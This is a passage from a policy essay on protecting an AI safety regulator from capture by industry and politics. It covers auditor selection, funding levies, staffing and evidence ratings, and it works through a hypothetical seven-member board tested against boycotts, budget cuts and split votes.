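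These results support legal independence more strongly than most worldwide studies of elections do. One reason may be that the European and OECD samples are mostly countries where governments obey the law. Hartlyn and colleagues likewise found that appointment rules worked in the less corrupt countries of Latin America. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because the banking study covers a much wider range of countries. None of this research directly measured independence from the companies an agency regulates.

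### How AI companies could capture their regulator

Hanretty and Koop quote the political scientist Martino Maggetti, who wrote that an agency "cannot be a servant of two masters". He expected an agency under strong political influence to be fairly independent of industry, and the reverse may also hold. Hanretty and Koop's index gives an agency a higher score for independence from politicians if it is funded by industry fees rather than government grants. An AI regulator funded entirely by AI companies would get the top score on that item.

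The most obvious danger is letting developers choose and pay their own auditors. *Public vs Private Bodies*, by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine systems of inspection, including those for aircraft, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. It concludes that auditors' wish to be hired again gives them a reason to be lenient if the audited company chooses them, and to do good work if a public body does. The paper bases this conclusion on earlier research and does not measure how well the nine systems worked.

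Competition between auditors can make the problem worse. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that a credible market would stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones, and wants rules for the auditors companies hire under the White House accord. Auditing firms would profit from such rules, but the argument is sound. If a thorough audit takes three months and a superficial one two weeks, a developer in a hurry will prefer the superficial one unless someone checks the quality.

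Testers outside government also depend on the companies for access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reviews research showing that developers decide who may examine their models and in what form. Testers who can only type questions and read the answers cannot carry out many rigorous checks, and researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, many assessment organisations are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Even without threats, testers who want access to the next model have a reason to soften their report on the current one, just as electoral commissioners may rule cautiously before a budget vote.

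Staff can also tie a regulator to the companies it oversees. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, notes that regulators need experts who have worked in the industry, and that industry usually pays better. Officials who hope to work for a company later have a reason to please it now. Scott Gottlieb, who headed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing his resignation. The move lets critics suspect that he had favoured Pfizer, though it does not prove that he did. More than half of the regulators in an OECD survey put no restrictions on the jobs that their professional staff could take before or after working there. Strict limits can drive away the people a regulator most needs, and only a few companies employ large numbers of people who understand frontier models.

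Even a well-funded AI regulator might need equipment from the companies it regulates, like an electoral commission borrowing its ballot boxes from a party. The main American cloud computing providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all sell AI products, so a regulator might have to rent computers from the companies whose products it was testing.

### Remedies, and the case for industry money

Governments, rather than AI companies, could choose the auditors. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes audits to check whether a company's staff still understand the research that AI systems carry out. It describes compulsory outside audits, in which the company cannot choose the auditor, as a strong safeguard against conflicts of interest.

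Stein and colleagues cite the best evidence for this remedy, an experiment on pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) compared factories that chose and paid their own environmental auditors with factories to which the researchers assigned auditors at random. They paid the assigned auditors from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment alone contributed. A factory's emissions are also much easier to recheck than a judgement about a model's safety.

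Randomly assigning auditors would work less well if only three or four organisations could test frontier models. Each might already have contracts with several developers, and a company could guess which auditor it would get. But a government that chose auditors itself could send a hostile one to a company it disliked.

AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains in a blog post that insurers can act as private regulators because they want to reduce risk so they can offer cheaper policies and pay fewer claims. Car insurers, for example, have paid for safety training and monitored how customers drive.

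AI insurers have no comparable record of accidents from which to calculate prices. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* describes a wave of policies that exclude AI risks. It recommends a national database of AI incidents and government support, like that for nuclear power, for catastrophic losses that private insurers could not absorb. Such support would make insurance less effective at preventing the largest disasters. If the government paid for all losses above $10 billion, an insurer would have no financial reason to distinguish between a $10 billion disaster and a much larger one. Insurance therefore looks more useful for frequent, moderate harms than for the catastrophes that frontier regulation is mainly meant to prevent.

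Nguyen and colleagues' plan to keep AI companies' money out of safety standards would do more good than applying the same rule to laboratory equipment, because the people who set the pass mark have more influence than those who run the test. Nguyen and colleagues would also try to make testing a profession, with stable careers, scholarships in return for public service, and rules on conflicts of interest, so that fewer people would treat it as a step towards a company job.

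There is also a good case for using industry money and expertise. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman argue that the people who understand AI best mostly work for the companies that build it, and that government moves too slowly to write good technical rules. They want government to decide which harms to prevent, and independent verification organisations to design and run the tests. Freedman runs Fathom, a group that campaigns for this system. An article in Lawfare favours an industry body under federal supervision, and points out that every major frontier company except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, which coordinates its members' work on risk. Membership of the forum is voluntary, and it has no legal powers or government supervision.

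Money from industry could also pay for a regulator of adequate size. Stein and colleagues think a large economy may need hundreds of public employees to audit AI. The American centre's $10 million a year would provide only about $33,000 for each of 300 people, with nothing left for computers. Industry fees would spare taxpayers the cost and make the regulator less vulnerable to cuts like those Mexico's legislators made.

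The danger of industry funding depends on whether companies can bargain over the money or withdraw it. The AI Now Institute cites a 2022 estimate that industry fees pay for 65 per cent of the FDA's work. The agency renegotiates the fees with drug companies every five years and reports to them on how it spends the money. Companies would have much less influence if the law set a levy by formula and each developer had to pay it whatever the regulator decided. The levy would still depend on the size of the industry, so a regulator might hesitate to make decisions that would shrink the industry.

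### How strong the evidence is for each feature

The table rates the features that reformers most often propose. "Well supported" means that several kinds of evidence agree and that the reason for the effect probably holds for AI. "Weakly supported" means that the evidence is thin or conflicting. "Untested" means that nobody has made a useful comparison.

| Feature | Rating | Evidence for it | Main doubt for AI |
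|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party nomination | Well supported | Latin American elections improved when no party controlled the commission; protected agencies attract partisan appointees | Guards against party control, not industry influence |
| Staggered terms | Untested | Studies measured the length of terms, not whether they ended on different dates | One government may still fill most seats over time |
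| A rule for unfilled seats | Weakly supported | The FEC's vacancies show the harm, but few bodies have tried a remedy | Vacancies would do damage sooner |
| Voting thresholds | Weakly supported | Thresholds determine who can block a decision, but no study shows which works best | Developers may gain from deadlock |
| Multi-year funding | Weakly supported | Mexico's cuts show the harm, but budget rules made no measurable difference across countries | Testing costs are hard to predict |
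| Guaranteed access | Untested | Electoral commissions hold the ballots themselves, so the problem hardly arises | Companies may comply only in part |
| Professional staff | Well supported | Capacity goes with better elections, and staffing with better competition authorities | Companies can outbid the regulator for experts |
| Published findings | Weakly supported | Openness helps losers check a result, but publicity can also lower trust | Some findings must stay secret |
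| Court review | Well supported | Independent courts have corrected electoral commissions | Judges may be slow or defer on national security |

The ratings describe the evidence for each feature, not its importance. Guaranteed access is untested, but without it a regulator can examine only what companies choose to show, so its other protections have little value. Evidence may come fairly soon, because researchers could compare what the European Commission learns about models through its new legal powers with what the British institute learns about the same models through agreements.

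The claim that party nominees make better decisions than neutral experts would probably be rated "weakly supported". The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that one party should not choose all the members. Albania and the FEC are good reasons to keep party nominees out of daily operations and to decide in advance what happens when they disagree.

The rating for court review assumes that the courts are independent. Thailand's judges helped capture its election commission, and Hanretty and Koop's result for the rule of law suggests that weak courts undermine most other protections too.

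### An imaginary regulator and four shocks

Suppose a parliamentary democracy creates a seven-member AI safety board, and the country's constitution allows all the rules below. In the United States, several of these rules would conflict with Supreme Court rulings on who may appoint and dismiss officials.

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Members | The two largest parties in parliament, A and B, each name three. Those six choose a chair from outside politics, or the chief justice does so if they have not agreed within 60 days |
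| Terms | Six years, not renewable. One seat from each party comes up every two years, and a member may stay for up to six months after a term ends |
| Empty seats | Each party names a substitute along with each member. The substitute takes over if the seat becomes empty, until the party fills it |
| Votes | A decision needs four votes, including at least one from each party's members |
| Staff | The board chooses a head of testing by five votes, for one seven-year term. Testers may not work for a developer for a year after leaving |
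| Tests | A developer gives full access 60 days before a release. The staff publish a recommendation 30 days before it, which takes effect unless the board changes it within 14 days |
| Delays | The staff can delay a release by 30 days, and by 30 more if they find new evidence. Only the board can delay it further |
| Money | The board gets 100 million a year, of which 70 million comes from a levy on developers in proportion to their spending on training, and 30 million from parliament's annual budget. It keeps 50 million in reserve |
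| Appeals | A developer can appeal at any stage, and a judge must rule within ten days |

**No nominations for a year.** Two members' terms end on 1 January, one from each party, and neither party names a successor until the following January. Both members stay until the end of June, when their substitutes take over, so the board has seven members all year. If neither substitute were available, five members would remain from July and could still reach four votes. Because the terms are staggered, a year without nominations affects only two seats. If all the terms had ended together, the board would have consisted entirely of substitutes from July, with the chair's seat vacant.

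A party could still paralyse the board by withdrawing all its members and substitutes, much as opposition nominees resigned in Albania. But the staff's recommendations would keep taking effect, so the party would lose its influence without stopping the tests. The boycott would mainly prevent long delays to dangerous models, because only the board can extend a delay beyond 60 days.

If parliament cut its own contribution by 40 per cent, the board would lose 12 million, or 12 per cent of its income. To cut the whole budget by 40 per cent, parliament would have to amend the law on the levy. A governing majority could do that, but it would have to defend the change in public debate. The reserve would then cover the shortfall of 40 million a year for 15 months. After that, the board would have to dismiss testers unless a court or a new government had reversed the cut.

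The levy protects the board from legislators but makes it depend on a few companies. If one developer accounted for half of training spending, it would pay 35 million a year. If that company went bankrupt or moved abroad, the board would lose almost three times as much as the 12 million cut.

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model on 1 July and gives the staff access on 2 May. On 1 June the staff recommend a delay because they found that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. Party A's three members and the chair vote to allow the release, and Party B's three vote against. The motion has a 4–3 majority but fails because none of Party B's members voted for it, so the delay stands. The developer must wait until 31 July, or until 30 August if the staff find new evidence. It can then release the model unless at least one of Party A's members joins a vote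 to extend the delay.

Under the FEC's rules, a three–three split would have let the developer release the model on 1 July. Here the staff's judgement decides for up to 60 days. If the staff had recommended release and only Party B's members had wanted a delay, the model would have gone out on time. This makes the head of testing very powerful. Ennser-Jedenastik's results suggest that parties would compete hardest for that post, which is why filling it takes five votes. Those votes may be difficult to find, and a deputy might then run the tests for months with less authority to resist pressure.

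The 60 days begin only when the staff confirm that they have full access, so a company that refuses access delays its own release. The delay requires no board vote, so a split between the parties cannot help the company. If the company thinks the staff have asked for too much, a judge decides within ten days. Under the voluntary agreements in Britain and the United States, a company can refuse access and still release its model on schedule.

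This rule fails in some situations. A developer that uses a powerful model only internally has no release to delay, so the law would need separate inspections and fines. A company might hand over a weaker version of the model and call it the final one, which the staff could detect only by checking the company's records. A company might also leave the country's market, and businesses that relied on its products would press the government to relax the rule. People could still download foreign models, whatever the board decided.
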